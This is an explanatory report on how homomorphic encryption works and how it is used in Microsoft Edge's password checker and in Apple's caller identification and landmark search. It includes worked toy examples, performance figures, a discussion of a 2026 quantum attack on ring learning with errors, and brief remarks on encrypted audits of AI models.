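# Homomorphic encryption in deployed products, and what it suggests for auditing AI models

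## How a server computes on data it cannot read, and what it costs

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the secret key can read it. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a server must decrypt the data to search or score it, and then the server's owner and anyone who breaks in can read it. Cryptographers posed the problem of computing on encrypted data in 1978. Craig Gentry, then a doctoral student at Stanford, found the first general solution in 2009, but it was far too slow to use.

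Microsoft's Edge browser uses homomorphic encryption to check saved passwords against lists of leaked ones, and Apple's iPhones use it to identify callers and recognise landmarks in photos. In 2026, language models such as Bel-0 also began to run under encryption. Companies keep their models' weights (the numbers that training produces) secret, and outside auditors would like to do the same with their test questions. Running models under encryption has encouraged the hope that an audit could protect both. How far the existing products support that hope depends on what they compute, which in turn depends on which computations run efficiently under encryption.

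### Adding 5 and 7

Suppose a client wants a server to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. In a toy scheme, the client picks a secret key, say 37, and both sides keep only the last four digits of any result. To encrypt 5, the client multiplies it by 100 and adds a small random error, say 3, which gives 503. It then hides 503 by adding the secret key times a fresh random number. If the random number is 412, the result is 503 + 412 × 37 = 15,747, which is cut to 5747. The ciphertext (the encrypted form of the number) is the pair (412, 5747). Encrypting 7 with the random number 268 and the error −2 gives (268, 614).

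The server adds the two pairs and gets (680, 6361), which it cannot read. The client subtracts 680 × 37 from 6361 and takes the result modulo 10,000, which gives 1201. It then rounds to the nearest hundred and divides by 100 to get 12.

Anyone could break the toy by trying all 10,000 possible keys. Real schemes replace the single secret number with a list of thousands, but they divide the work between client and server in the same way. In the library that Apple uses, the client encrypts and decrypts, while the server computes on ciphertexts and never has the decryption key (Boemer, Tarbe and Rishi, 2024, *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption*). The server can also use its own data, such as a database or a trained model, and can leave it in plaintext (readable form) because it already owns that data. So the encryption usually protects only the client's data, and the server's data stays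 private because the server doesn't send it out.

The server also needs evaluation keys for anything beyond simple sums. Multiplying two toy ciphertexts leaves a result that contains the square of the secret key, so the client supplies an encrypted version of that square, which the server uses to turn the result back into a normal ciphertext. Evaluation keys are public in the sense that they don't let the server decrypt anything, but each user has a different set.

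The server cannot read the answer either. Kun (2026), a Google engineer who works on homomorphic encryption, reports that many people who want to use the technique eventually find that their server has to learn one bit of the result. For example, a server that checks an encrypted fingerprint can't determine whether it matches, and so whether to unlock a door. It can send the encrypted result back to the user for decryption, but a dishonest user can then falsely report a match. To prevent this, the user can be required to supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the decryption was correct and reveals nothing about the key, but this adds computation.

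### Noise, depth and the cost of a decision

The small errors in the toy example, 3 and −2, are the noise. Without them, an attacker could solve for the secret key with school algebra. The noise also limits what the server can do, because decryption rounds to the nearest hundred. Once the accumulated noise passes 50, the client rounds to the wrong number and gets no warning.

Noise grows slowly under addition, because the noises just add up. It grows almost as slowly when the server multiplies a ciphertext by a small number it knows. For example, tripling the encrypted 5 triples its noise from 3 to 9. Multiplying two ciphertexts makes the noise grow much faster. Underneath the masks, the server computes 503 × 698 and divides by 100, which gives about 3,511 instead of the exact 3,500, so the noise is now 11. If the server then squares that result (in a version of the toy example with room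 for larger numbers), the client decrypts 1,233 instead of the correct answer, 1,225.

The multiplicative depth, which is the number of multiplications that must be done one after another, therefore matters more than the total number. Multiplying eight encrypted numbers together always takes seven multiplications. The depth is 7 if they are done one after another, but only 3 if the numbers are multiplied in pairs and the results are then paired and multiplied until one remains.

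A designer who knows the depth in advance can choose parameters with enough room for the noise. Schemes used in this way have limited depth, and cryptographers usually call them "levelled". More room makes ciphertexts larger and every operation slower, even at the shallow steps of a deep computation. A fully homomorphic scheme has no depth limit. Gentry removed the limit with bootstrapping, in which the client gives the server an encryption of the secret key and the server runs the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces a new ciphertext of the same number, with only the noise that the procedure added. By repeating this, the server can continue computing indefinitely, but bootstrapping is the slowest part of homomorphic encryption.

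Comparisons and decisions take a lot of computation for a related reason. These schemes support only addition and multiplication, so the server has to build every other operation from those two. For example, to test whether two encrypted whole numbers are equal in a scheme whose arithmetic wraps around at the prime 65,537, the server can subtract one from the other and raise the difference to the power 65,536. By Fermat's little theorem, the result is 0 if the numbers are equal and 1 if they are not. This takes sixteen squarings in a row, while an ordinary processor can compare two unencrypted numbers in one instruction. Testing whether one encrypted number is greater than another generally takes even more computation.

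Branches add more computation. A normal program checks a condition and runs one of two pieces of code. A server that cannot see the condition has to run both and combine the results, multiplying one by the encrypted condition and the other by its opposite. It also cannot leave a loop early or skip database records that don't match. In *SoK*, a survey of more than 125 works, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat this inability to see the data as the basic constraint on all encrypted programs. Much of the engineering in deployed systems goes into avoiding this constraint.

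Two schemes recur in this report. BFV (named after Brakerski, Fan and Vercauteren) computes exactly on whole numbers, so it suits lookups, such as checking whether a phone number matches. CKKS (after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song) computes approximately on real numbers and treats the noise as rounding error, which suits machine learning. Both are practical only because they pack thousands of values into one ciphertext and process them together.

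### What it costs in 2026

Writing an efficient program for either scheme by hand takes a team of cryptographers. Google's open-source compiler, HEIR, is meant to make this easier. *HEIR* (Ali, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a common framework for the main techniques, software libraries and hardware. In August 2026, Kun announced in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) that HEIR could convert trained AI models to run on encrypted inputs, and released four examples. His longer companion article gives the timings.

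| Model | Encrypted, one CPU thread | Encrypted, one GPU | Plaintext, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud detector, 3 layers | 2 seconds | not given | 0.5 milliseconds |
| Network anomaly detector | 30 seconds | not given | not given |
| Content recommender | 5 minutes | about 500 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
| Spoken-keyword detector, 10 convolutional layers | 20 minutes | not given | not given |

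The fraud detector is close to a best case for homomorphic encryption because its input fits in a single CKKS ciphertext and its network is shallow enough to need no bootstrapping. It takes 82 numbers describing a card transaction and passes them through layers of 128, 64 and 2 units. Running it on encrypted data still takes 2 seconds, about 4,000 times as long as in plaintext, and the first layer accounts for 1.2 of those seconds. The output also loses about two bits of precision, which did not change the classification in Kun's example.

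A real service would also need time that the 2 seconds leave out. Kun did not simulate a network or count the time each user needs to generate and upload evaluation keys. The server also spends another 0.6 seconds preparing the model's weights, but only once per model.

The recommender's slowdown depends on the hardware being compared. Kun's colleagues reported the 500 milliseconds on a single GPU roughly comparable to Nvidia's H100. He calculates a 50-fold slowdown from a plaintext time of 10 milliseconds, but that time comes from a CPU. When both run on a CPU, the encrypted version takes 5 minutes, 30,000 times as long as the plaintext version. The GPU figure is still more useful for planning a service, because users will accept a half-second wait. The keyword detector's 20 minutes probably overstates the difficulty, since Kun already knew of several faults in it that he could fix.

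The size of the keys may soon be a worse problem than speed. The largest of these examples needs about 40 GiB of evaluation keys for each user, most of it to support bootstrapping. A service with a million such users would have to store some 43 petabytes of keys. By Kun's estimate, moving one user's keys from disk to a GPU takes hundreds of milliseconds, as long as the computation itself, and the GPU can't serve anyone else while the keys fill its memory. He doubts that this is improving, since newer schemes that promise more speed tend to need larger keys. Kun therefore looks for applications with few simultaneous users and a strong need for secrecy on both sides, such as a manufacturer diagnosing a customer's factory machine, or two businesses producing a joint monthly report, for which a week-long computation would be acceptable. Applications that don't use bootstrapping avoid much of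 the problem, and he gives Apple's as an example.

### The assumption underneath

The data stays private only if nobody can work out the key from a ciphertext. BFV and CKKS rely on the difficulty of a problem called ring learning with errors to prevent this.

Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* (2026) illustrates the version without rings. Given 2a + 3b = 13 and a + 4b = 14, anyone can find a = 2 and b = 3. If a hidden error of +1 is added to the first total and −1 to the second, the same algebra gives the wrong answer, a = 3.4 and b = 2.4. Nobody has found a fast way to recover hundreds of unknowns from equations with such errors. Mathematicians can restate the task as finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The ring version uses equations between polynomials instead of separate equations, so one short polynomial replaces a large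 table of numbers. This makes the ciphertexts compact and the arithmetic fast, but it also gives the lattice a structure that an attacker might exploit.

Doubts about that structure existed before the autumn of 2026. A well-known 2012 proof that ring learning with errors is hard assumes that certain problems on "ideal" lattices are hard, and a June 2026 post on the cr.yp.to blog argued that no expert would now advocate relying on that assumption. Doubt about the assumption weakens the proof but does not by itself provide a way to break ring learning with errors.

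On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that one of its internal Claude models had found. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers whom the company had briefed two weeks earlier, released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. According to the assessment, the algorithm solves some versions of ring learning with errors in quasi-polynomial time. For a fixed number of components in the lattice, the running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the degree of the polynomials. At that rate, going from n = 256 to n = 512 multiplies the work by about 2^17, compared with 2^256 for an attack that takes 2^n steps. Both formulas leave out constants, which are enormous for Anthropic's algorithm.

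They are so large that the panel sees no present danger to ML-KEM, the American standard for exchanging keys, which rests on a related problem. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking its smallest version. Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and its other papers strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure. CIRG mentions separate work, derived from an OpenAI result, that slightly speeds up attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers. The panel expects the quantum attack to improve and recommends continuing the move to the new standards.

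The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put it less calmly. Before the paper was public, he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that one could no longer consider ring learning with errors hard for quantum computers, though the attack was impractical. In a later update, reproduced in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), he added that the computation the attack needs also grows exponentially with the number of components, and that the effect on encryption might depend heavily on whether anyone can improve this.

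CIRG never mentions homomorphic encryption, and it is hard to find a published estimate of how much computation the attack would need at the parameters homomorphic encryption uses. Goldwasser (2026), who co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, makes the general judgement in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten today's deployed systems. The standards are an imperfect guide because the attack's advantage grows with the polynomial degree n, which they keep small. ML-KEM fixes n at 256 and gains strength by adding components, and Ryan (2026) points out in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standardised schemes never go beyond n = 1024. Homomorphic encryption uses a single component and a very large n. A CKKS ciphertext holds half as many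 values as the degree, so the 32,000 or so values that Kun fits into one imply an n of about 65,000.

On that count, homomorphic encryption looks more exposed than ML-KEM to this kind of attack. That doesn't mean the attack is practical against homomorphic encryption, or even close. Ryan notes that the size of the modulus (the point at which the arithmetic wraps around) and of the errors also has an outsized effect, and homomorphic encryption uses far larger moduli than ML-KEM. Until someone calculates how the attack performs at those sizes, the statement by Boemer, Tarbe and Rishi that ring learning with errors is "quantum resistant" is less certain than it was in 2024. Aaronson expects the fallback to be lattices without the ring structure. These would probably suit homomorphic encryption badly because they need larger keys, and storing keys is already difficult.

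### Three tests of maturity

"Deployed" can describe a demonstration with a hundred users or a feature on a billion phones, so this report applies three separate tests to the products in the following sections.

Scale of use is the number of people and requests a system serves in ordinary operation. It shows whether the engineering, including key storage, works in practice. A benchmark on one machine provides little evidence of this.

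The complexity of the computation depends mainly on its multiplicative depth, along with how much data the server has to process and whether it needs bootstrapping. The number of users is a poor guide to complexity, since a lookup used by a billion people may be far simpler than a fraud detector that hasn't been deployed.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the server and other parties can still learn, and under which assumptions. The encryption hides the inputs, the outputs and every value in between, but other parts of the service can still leak information. *Protecting cloud data the moment encryption stops* (Cerf, 2026) describes how access patterns, meaning which records a system accesses and when, can be revealing even while the contents stay encrypted. Each query also exposes the network address it arrives from and its time of arrival, and the client may learn something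 about the server's data from the answer. Homomorphic encryption also does not by itself prove that the server ran the promised computation. A server could use a different database or model and still return a valid ciphertext, and the client could not detect the swap from the decrypted result alone.

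## Exact lookups: leaked passwords in Edge and caller identification on the iPhone

The first widely used products built on homomorphic encryption look for an exact match in a list that the server holds. Microsoft's Password Monitor checks for leaked passwords in Edge, and Apple's Live Caller ID Lookup identifies callers on the iPhone. The equality test described earlier takes sixteen squarings in a row for a single comparison, and these lists can hold billions of entries, so both companies needed a way to compare that takes much less computation.

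### How Edge checks a password

Microsoft began testing Password Monitor in June 2020 and released it with Edge 88 in January 2021, as Neowin reported in *Microsoft Edge will now let you know if your password is compromised*. Users have to sign in to the browser and turn the feature on. According to Microsoft's *Password Monitor* feature page, Edge then scans all saved passwords at once and afterwards checks each one whenever the user saves it or the browser fills it in.

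Microsoft Research's *Password Monitor*, the post that announced the release, describes the steps. Each check begins with an oblivious pseudo-random function (OPRF), a protocol that gives the browser a scrambled version, or hash, of the credential, computed with a secret that only the server has. The browser gets the hash without learning the secret or revealing the credential to the server.

One common construction uses powers of numbers. Suppose the credential corresponds to the number 3 and all arithmetic wraps around at 23. The browser picks a random exponent, 4, and sends 3⁴, which is 12 modulo 23. The server raises 12 to its secret exponent, 5, and returns 18. The browser then cancels its exponent by cubing 18, which gives 13. Cubing works because powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps here, and 4 × 3 is one more than 11. The result equals 3⁵, which is what the server would have computed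 from the 3 it never saw. Hashing a guess requires the server's exponent, so an attacker can't hash a dictionary of guesses offline and has to ask the server about each one.

If the browser sent the 13 back for checking, the server could use its own exponent to hash likely passwords until one of them gave 13. The browser therefore encrypts the hash under its own key, using homomorphic encryption, and sends the ciphertext. The server compares it with the leaked credentials, and the browser decrypts the answer, which is either true or false.

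### A product that is zero only on a match

The comparison method comes from Chen, Laine and Rindal (2017), in *Fast Private Set Intersection from Homomorphic Encryption*. Private set intersection is a protocol that finds the items two parties have in common without revealing the others. The server subtracts each entry d on its list from the client's encrypted value x, multiplies all the differences together, and multiplies the result by a random non-zero number r:

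r · ∏(x − d)

Take the list {3, 8, 12} and work modulo 17. If x is 8, the differences are 5, 0 and −4, so the product is 0 whatever r is. If x is 5, they are 2, −3 and −7, whose product is 42, or 8 modulo 17. With r = 6, the client decrypts 14. Another r would have given another number, and every value from 1 to 16 is equally likely, so the client learns that 5 is not on the list and nothing else about it. The product can't reach 0 by accident, because 17 is prime. (Chen and colleagues used 8,519,681 in place of 17.)

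A single product now replaces a whole list of equality tests, but its multiplicative depth is still high. For a list of 16.8 million entries, the largest that Chen and colleagues tried, their formula gives a depth of 25 even when the server multiplies in pairs. Most of the paper is about reducing this depth.

The first trick is for the server to multiply out the brackets in advance. Modulo 17, (x − 3)(x − 8)(x − 12) equals x³ + 11x² + 3x + 1. The server knows the coefficients because it knows the list. If the client sends encryptions of x, x² and x³, the server only has to multiply ciphertexts by known numbers and add them, which takes relatively little computation. The client can compute the powers before encrypting, when arithmetic takes almost no time. Sending every power for a long list would take too much traffic, so the client sends a selection and the server multiplies those together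 to get the rest.

The server can also split its list into pieces and compute a separate, shorter polynomial for each. This lowers the depth, but the server must return a reply for each piece.

Finally, both sides sort their items into bins, so that the server compares only items in the same bin. Each bin takes one slot of a packed ciphertext, so a single operation works on thousands of bins. The client can put only one item in each bin, so it places them using cuckoo hashing. Every item has three possible bins. If a new item lands in an occupied bin, the old item moves to one of its other bins, and this repeats until every item has a place. The server can't see which of the three bins the client used, so it stores each of its own items in all three.

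In the test with 16.8 million items on the server, the client had up to 5,535 items and used 8,192 bins. The server's bins held up to 6,798 entries each, and it split each bin into 128 pieces of about 53 entries. The client sent nine encrypted powers, and by the paper's formula the depth fell from 25 to 3, which is shallow enough to avoid bootstrapping. The server took 71 seconds to prepare its list and 36 seconds to answer on one thread, and the two sides exchanged 12.5 MB.

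Chen and colleagues ran their protocol against an earlier one by Pinkas and colleagues. That protocol uses oblivious transfer, in which a sender passes on one of several messages without learning which one the receiver got. The table gives total times on one thread over a very fast network, for 5,535 client items. (The settings that were fastest for the longest list used more traffic than the 12.5 MB above.)

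| Server's list | Homomorphic encryption | Oblivious transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1.8 seconds, 2.6 MB | 0.7 seconds, 2.1 MB |
| 1 million | 8.6 seconds, 5.6 MB | 3.1 seconds, 30.4 MB |
| 16.8 million | 105 seconds, 20.1 MB | 40 seconds, 480 MB |

Homomorphic encryption was slower in every row of the table, and it reduced traffic only for long lists. But on a connection of 10 megabits per second, the largest test took 120 seconds with it and 449 seconds without it.

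The next year, *Labeled PSI from Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Malicious Security* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) added the OPRF step and support for items of any length. Matching 512 items against a million took 1 second and 4 MB, and matching 1,024 against 268 million took 12 seconds on several threads and less than 18 MB. Microsoft cites this paper and the 2017 one for Edge. *Labeled PSI from homomorphic encryption with reduced computation and communication* (Cong, Cruz Moreno and colleagues, 2021) reduced the number of homomorphic multiplications so that it grows only with the square root of the list's length.

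The client still can't check that the server ran the promised computation. A malicious server could, for example, report every item as a match, and Chen and colleagues thought that preventing this efficiently would be "extremely challenging". The problem is tolerable in a password checker, since Microsoft gains little from false alarms. An auditor would find it harder to accept, because the company under audit may gain a great deal from a false result.

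### What two bytes of a username reveal

Searching billions of credentials for every query would still be too slow, so Microsoft splits the database into shards by the first two bytes of a hash of the username. The browser computes the same two bytes and sends them unencrypted with its query, and the server searches only the matching shard. Two bytes have 65,536 possible values, so with 4 billion credentials, each shard holds about 61,000.

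Other breach checkers send similar prefixes. In *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials*, Li, Pal and colleagues (2019) measured how much these prefixes would help an attacker who sees the query, knows the username and can try passwords on the user's other accounts. Have I Been Pwned, a popular breach-checking service, receives 20 bits of a hash of the password. In simulations of users who had not appeared in a breach before, those bits let the attacker guess 71% of passwords within 1,000 tries, twelve times the success rate without them. Google's first design, which used 16 bits of a hash of the username and password together, raised the success rate tenfold. A prefix computed from the username alone, as in Edge, did not help the attacker guess the password, provided that people don't base their passwords on their usernames.

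The two-byte prefix does reveal something about the username. Google's engineers estimated that the world has 3.9 billion usernames, so about 60,000 of them share any given prefix. That protects the user reasonably well from someone who has no idea who is asking, but poorly from someone with a short list of suspects, because the prefix will usually match only one of 1,000 candidate usernames.

*Might I Get Pwned* (2021), a later paper on breach checking, states that Password Monitor "reveals the username completely to the server". This conflicts with Microsoft's description, in which the server receives only the two bytes, and Microsoft was in a better position to know. The difference may be small in practice, because users have to be signed in to a Microsoft account and the announcement mentions no relay to hide their network addresses. Microsoft may well be able to tell who is checking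 a password without learning the password itself.

### The same job without homomorphic encryption

Google's Password Checkup, which started in 2019 as an extension for the Chrome browser, solves the same problem with older cryptography. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) describes a protocol that begins with the same exchange as the toy OPRF above. This gives the browser the hash of its credential raised to the server's secret exponent. The server also sends the whole shard, with every entry hashed and raised to the same exponent, and the browser looks for its own value there. Without the exponent, the browser can't work out which credentials the other entries represent.

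Google and Microsoft therefore differ mainly in the last step, where Google sends the list to the client and Microsoft sends an encrypted query to the server that holds the list. Google's method requires a download of about 435 KB per billion credentials, or 1.7 MB for a database the size of Microsoft's. To hinder mass guessing, the client also has to run a deliberately slow hash, which takes about 0.7 seconds and 256 MB of memory. Thomas and colleagues planned to replace the original prefix with one based only on the username, and by 2021 *Might I Get Pwned* described Password Checkup as working that way, so it now reveals about as much as Edge does.

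Google also published better evidence of use than Microsoft did. In its first month the extension had nearly 670,000 users and checked 21 million logins, of which 1.5% used leaked credentials. Microsoft said only that Edge had "millions of users", without saying how many used the password feature. Its announcement includes no query counts, timings or traffic figures.

This gives little reason to think that password checking needed homomorphic encryption. After Microsoft divides its database, each search covers about 61,000 entries, which is close to the size in the first row of the table, where the older method was faster and used less traffic. The comparison isn't exact, because Edge often checks one credential at a time instead of thousands, and Microsoft improved the protocol before using it. But a less demanding alternative clearly existed, and Google was running it on a database of similar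 size.

It is unclear whether Edge still runs the 2021 protocol. On its support page in August 2026, Microsoft described the passwords Edge checks simply as "hashed and encrypted", which would fit both the original design and Google's.

### How an iPhone looks up a caller

Apple introduced Live Caller ID Lookup with iOS 18 in 2024. It uses private information retrieval, a protocol that fetches a database record without revealing to the server which one. Sending the whole database to the phone would also keep the lookup private, and for years iPhone apps did something similar. In *How We Made Truecaller Finally Work on iPhone*, Alnaqah (2025) recounts that Truecaller, a caller identification service that can identify billions of numbers, had to load a limited list onto each phone in advance and keep it up to date. In 2023 the company tried a shortcut that took a screenshot of the incoming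 call and read the number from it.

With private information retrieval, the phone sends an encrypted selector. Suppose the server holds four records, 20, 35, 11 and 48, and the phone wants the third. The phone encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 separately and sends all four ciphertexts. The server multiplies each record by the matching ciphertext and adds the results. The phone decrypts the sum and gets 11: 20 × 0 + 35 × 0 + 11 × 1 + 48 × 0 = 11. The server can't tell the encrypted 1 from the encrypted 0s, and it treats every record the same way.

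A database of a million records would need a selector with a million entries. To avoid this, the server can arrange the records in a square of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and the client can send two selectors of 1,000 entries each. The server uses the first selector to reduce the square to a single encrypted row, and the second to pick one record from that row. The first step multiplies ciphertexts only by records that the server can read. The second step multiplies ciphertexts by each other but doesn't multiply the results again, so the lookup stays very shallow.

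The square doesn't reduce the number of records the server has to process. It can't skip any, so every lookup still touches all million.

The phone knows the caller's number but not its position in the database, so it also needs a way to find that position. *Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024) explains that Apple uses cuckoo hashing for this. The server gives each phone number a small set of possible buckets and moves entries around until they all fit. The phone works out the possible buckets from the number and fetches them. Apple arranges the two tables of buckets in rectangles with unequal sides, which can reduce the number of computationally intensive multiplications in the second step. Together with smaller evaluation keys, these changes cut the retrieval's computation and traffic by a factor of two to three. The phone has to keep only a small description of the database's layout,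 which rarely changes.

Private information retrieval protects less than private set intersection. Thomas and colleagues point out that it hides the query from the server but does not limit what the client learns about the database. A phone that decrypts a bucket may see other people's entries in it. This hardly matters for caller identification, because the service is meant to give out names. An audit meant to protect both the test questions and the model would need to limit what each side learns, so Edge's protocol is the closer precedent, even though it protects its users' anonymity less.

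### Who runs the server, and what it learns

The company behind the app, not Apple, runs the caller database. Apple's *Understanding how Live Caller ID Lookup preserves privacy* lists two further protections that keep this company from learning who is asking.

One safeguard is a pair of relays run by different parties. The first removes the phone's network address and can't see where the request is going. The second, which belongs to an outside provider, passes the request to the server. The other safeguard is a set of anonymous tokens based on the Privacy Pass standard. The app first confirms that the user is a customer and obtains a long-term token, which it hands to the operating system. The system then gets single-use tokens from the server and sends one with each query. The server can check that a token is genuine and unused but can't connect it to a customer. The app never sees the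 single-use tokens or the numbers the phone looks up.

Every lookup has to process every record it covers, so Truecaller divides its database into shards too, and the phone sends its choice of shard unencrypted. In Alnaqah's simplified example, with eight shards, the server would learn that some Truecaller user had received a call from a number in a particular eighth of the database. Smaller shards would make the lookup faster but reveal more. Edge makes a similar trade-off, but here the relays and tokens make the leaked information much less useful, because the server can't link it to anyone. Much of the privacy therefore depends on organisations keeping their records apart. If the relay operators and the app's provider pooled their records, they could link a phone's address to a shard, though the encryption would still hide the number.

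iOS always sends two queries for each call, because if it sent only the one it needed, the server could infer how the user had set up the phone. One query checks whether to block the caller, and its one-bit answer has to arrive before the phone rings. The other fetches the caller's name, picture and category. Always sending both doubles the load on the provider. A caller lookup that took several seconds would be useless. Alnaqah calls a response time under 100 milliseconds a "realistic goal" when the server keeps all its shards in memory, though that figure is a target rather than a measured result.

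### From Apple's own features to other companies' apps

Apple uses private information retrieval for other exact lookups. When a business sends an email, the Mail app can fetch the company's logo without revealing to Apple which business sent it. When parents restrict a child's web access, the device can check a web address against a list of adult sites without disclosing the address. In both cases, the server's computation only selects an answer already stored in a table.

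Apple's open-source Swift library includes an example server for caller identification, so other companies can start from working code instead of designing their own encryption. *Wally* reports that improvements to the library's basic arithmetic made its BFV operations 20–25% faster. Developers can test an app without Apple's relays, but they have to apply to Apple through an onboarding form to have the relays set up.

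Truecaller announced its version in January 2025, for iOS 18.2 and later, and described itself as the first company to deploy Apple's framework at scale. Kumar (2025) reported in *Inside Truecaller's biggest iPhone update* that the update brought live caller identification to millions of iPhone users. By June, according to Alnaqah, the company was running Apple's library in production. This is useful evidence because Truecaller didn't invent the technology. Its engineers took a published library, put it on their own servers and used it for a service that has to respond while a phone is ringing. The number of encrypted queries those servers handle is not public.

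The URL filter that Apple added in iOS 26 extends the same arrangement to web browsing. An app's provider supplies a list of addresses to block, and the system checks an address with the provider's server before opening a connection. On its 2026 developer page *Verify identity and establish trust*, Apple offers other developers the relays, tokens and retrieval systems behind its own products. People open far more web addresses than they receive calls, so a popular filter could put a much heavier load on these servers than caller identification does.

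## Similarity search: landmarks in Apple Photos

Apple's Enhanced Visual Search lets a user type "Golden Gate Bridge" and find every picture that shows the bridge, including photos with no location data. Looking up a phone number requires only an exact match, but two photos of the same bridge never contain the same data, so the server has to find the most similar entry in its database. It does this under encryption. Of the deployed products, Enhanced Visual Search comes closest to running a machine-learning model on encrypted data.

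### From photo to label

Apple's October 2024 article describes a model on the phone that checks each photo for a region that may contain a landmark. If it finds one, the phone turns that region into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images have similar lists. The phone then rounds each number to an 8-bit integer, which has 256 possible values. Rounding gives BFV the whole numbers it requires, and the lower precision keeps the encrypted request and reply small.

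Apple's servers hold embeddings of landmarks from around the world, grouped into clusters of similar ones. The phone stores a list of the clusters' centres, so it can find the cluster nearest to a photo's embedding by itself. It encrypts the embedding and sends it with the cluster's number, which the server can read.

The server scores the photo against the landmarks in the cluster and returns the encrypted scores, packed into one ciphertext, along with details such as the landmarks' names. The phone decrypts the scores, and a second model on the phone chooses a landmark based on the scores along with location information stored there, each landmark's popularity and how well the index covers it. The phone then adds that landmark's name to its own record of the photo.

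Enhanced Visual Search can misidentify where a photo was taken. Ben Lovejoy, quoted in *Privacy of Photos.app’s Enhanced Visual Search* (2025) on Michael Tsai's blog, found that it had placed several of his London skyline photos in San Francisco, Montreal and Shanghai.

### One level of multiplication

The server measures the similarity of two embeddings with a dot product, which multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and a photo of the Chapel Bridge in Lucerne had the embedding (6, 2, 3).

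| Landmark | Embedding | Dot product with (6, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chapel Bridge | (6, 3, 2) | 36 + 6 + 6 = 48 |
| Bran Castle | (3, −6, 2) | 18 − 12 + 6 = 12 |
| Eiffel Tower | (2, 3, 6) | 12 + 6 + 18 = 36 |

An identical embedding would have scored 49, so 48 is a very close match.

The server can compute all three scores together. It takes the Chapel Bridge's first number, Bran Castle's second and the Eiffel Tower's third, which form a diagonal of the table, (6, −6, 6). It multiplies this diagonal by the encrypted (6, 2, 3), position by position. It then rotates the encrypted list by one place to (2, 3, 6) and multiplies it by the next diagonal, (3, 2, 2). After another rotation, it multiplies (3, 6, 2) by the last diagonal, (2, 3, 3). The server adds the three results to get a single ciphertext containing the three scores, (48, 12, 36).

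The server multiplies encrypted numbers only by numbers it knows, and it never multiplies a result again. Because the computation needs only one level of multiplication, the polynomials can have a degree of 4,096, compared with about 65,000 in Kun's examples. In timings by Asi and colleagues, who developed the system at Apple, multiplying a ciphertext by known numbers took 0.02 milliseconds, while multiplying two ciphertexts took 2.5. A rotation took 0.5 milliseconds, so the server reorders the work to use about 28 rotations instead of 191 for an embedding of 192 numbers.

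Each layer of a neural network also begins with dot products, using the model's weights in place of the landmarks. A network then applies a non-linear step and feeds the result into another layer, whereas Apple's server stops after the dot products and leaves the comparison to the phone. Stopping there greatly reduces the depth of the encrypted computation. Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, built encrypted searches with CKKS. The computation had a depth of 4 when the client decrypted and ranked the scores, and 11 when the server had to decide under encryption whether a face matched.

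Returning raw scores also exposes the server's data. A modified phone could send an encrypted (1, 0, 0) and get back 6, 3 and 2, the first number of every embedding in the cluster. Two more queries would reveal the rest. Apple can accept this because its landmarks are hardly secret, but a company could not if the database held its model weights instead. Stronger protection for the server requires far more traffic. Asi and colleagues report that Panther, a system that reveals only the final matches, needs 93 to 284 MB per query for databases of 1 to 10 million entries.

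### Why encryption alone cost too much

Apple wanted a service that could answer tens of thousands of queries a second, with less than 1 MB of traffic per query and only a few megabytes of storage on the phone. In their conference slides, *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale*, Rishi and Mughees (2025) explain why the simpler designs failed.

Phones could download the index and search it themselves so that no query leaves the device, but the index takes up 1.2 GB for 5 million entries and 12 GB for 50 million. Sending the embedding unencrypted would be fast but not private, since attackers can partly reconstruct the original data from it. Asi and colleagues cite research that recovered up to 92% of the original text from its embedding.

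The remaining option was to encrypt the embedding and compare it with the whole database, as Tiptoe, a private web search system from 2023, does. For a database of 3.2 million entries, Apple's researchers estimated that Tiptoe would handle 909 queries a second on 10,000 processor cores, or about 11 seconds of one core's time per query, with 17.4 MB of traffic. They simulated Tiptoe instead of running it, and they say their estimates favour it. Tiptoe can't save work by skipping clusters, because the server could then rule out the skipped clusters as the location of the answer.

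### Hiding the cluster in a crowd

Apple's solution, a protocol called Wally, lets the server see the cluster number but hides which phone sent it. The server then has to search only that cluster. With 3.2 million entries in 256 clusters, that is about 12,500 entries per query.

The cluster number reveals something about the photo, because the landmarks in a cluster resemble one another. In *More Than You Expect!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) studied encrypted search systems that expose which records they return. They often inferred a query's category by combining those access patterns with a little outside knowledge, such as how common each category was.

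The phone sends its queries through a third party's relay, much as it does for caller identification, to keep the server from linking the cluster number to the user. Wally works in batches called epochs, and the phone sends each query in a randomly chosen second of the epoch. Otherwise the server might recognise, for example, a phone whose queries always arrived late because of a slow connection. The phone also adds fake queries for random clusters, which the server can't tell from real ones because both arrive encrypted.

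On average, a phone sends only one or two fake queries for each real one. These would offer little protection to someone using the system alone, but across 500,000 phones they add a large random number to every cluster's total, which hides any single real query. Each phone draws its number of fakes from a negative binomial distribution, because many small independent draws from it add up to one large draw of the same type. The total is therefore as random as if a single trusted party had added all the fakes, and the phones don't have to coordinate. If a tenth of the phones were modified to send no fakes, the rest could make up for it by sending 11% more each.

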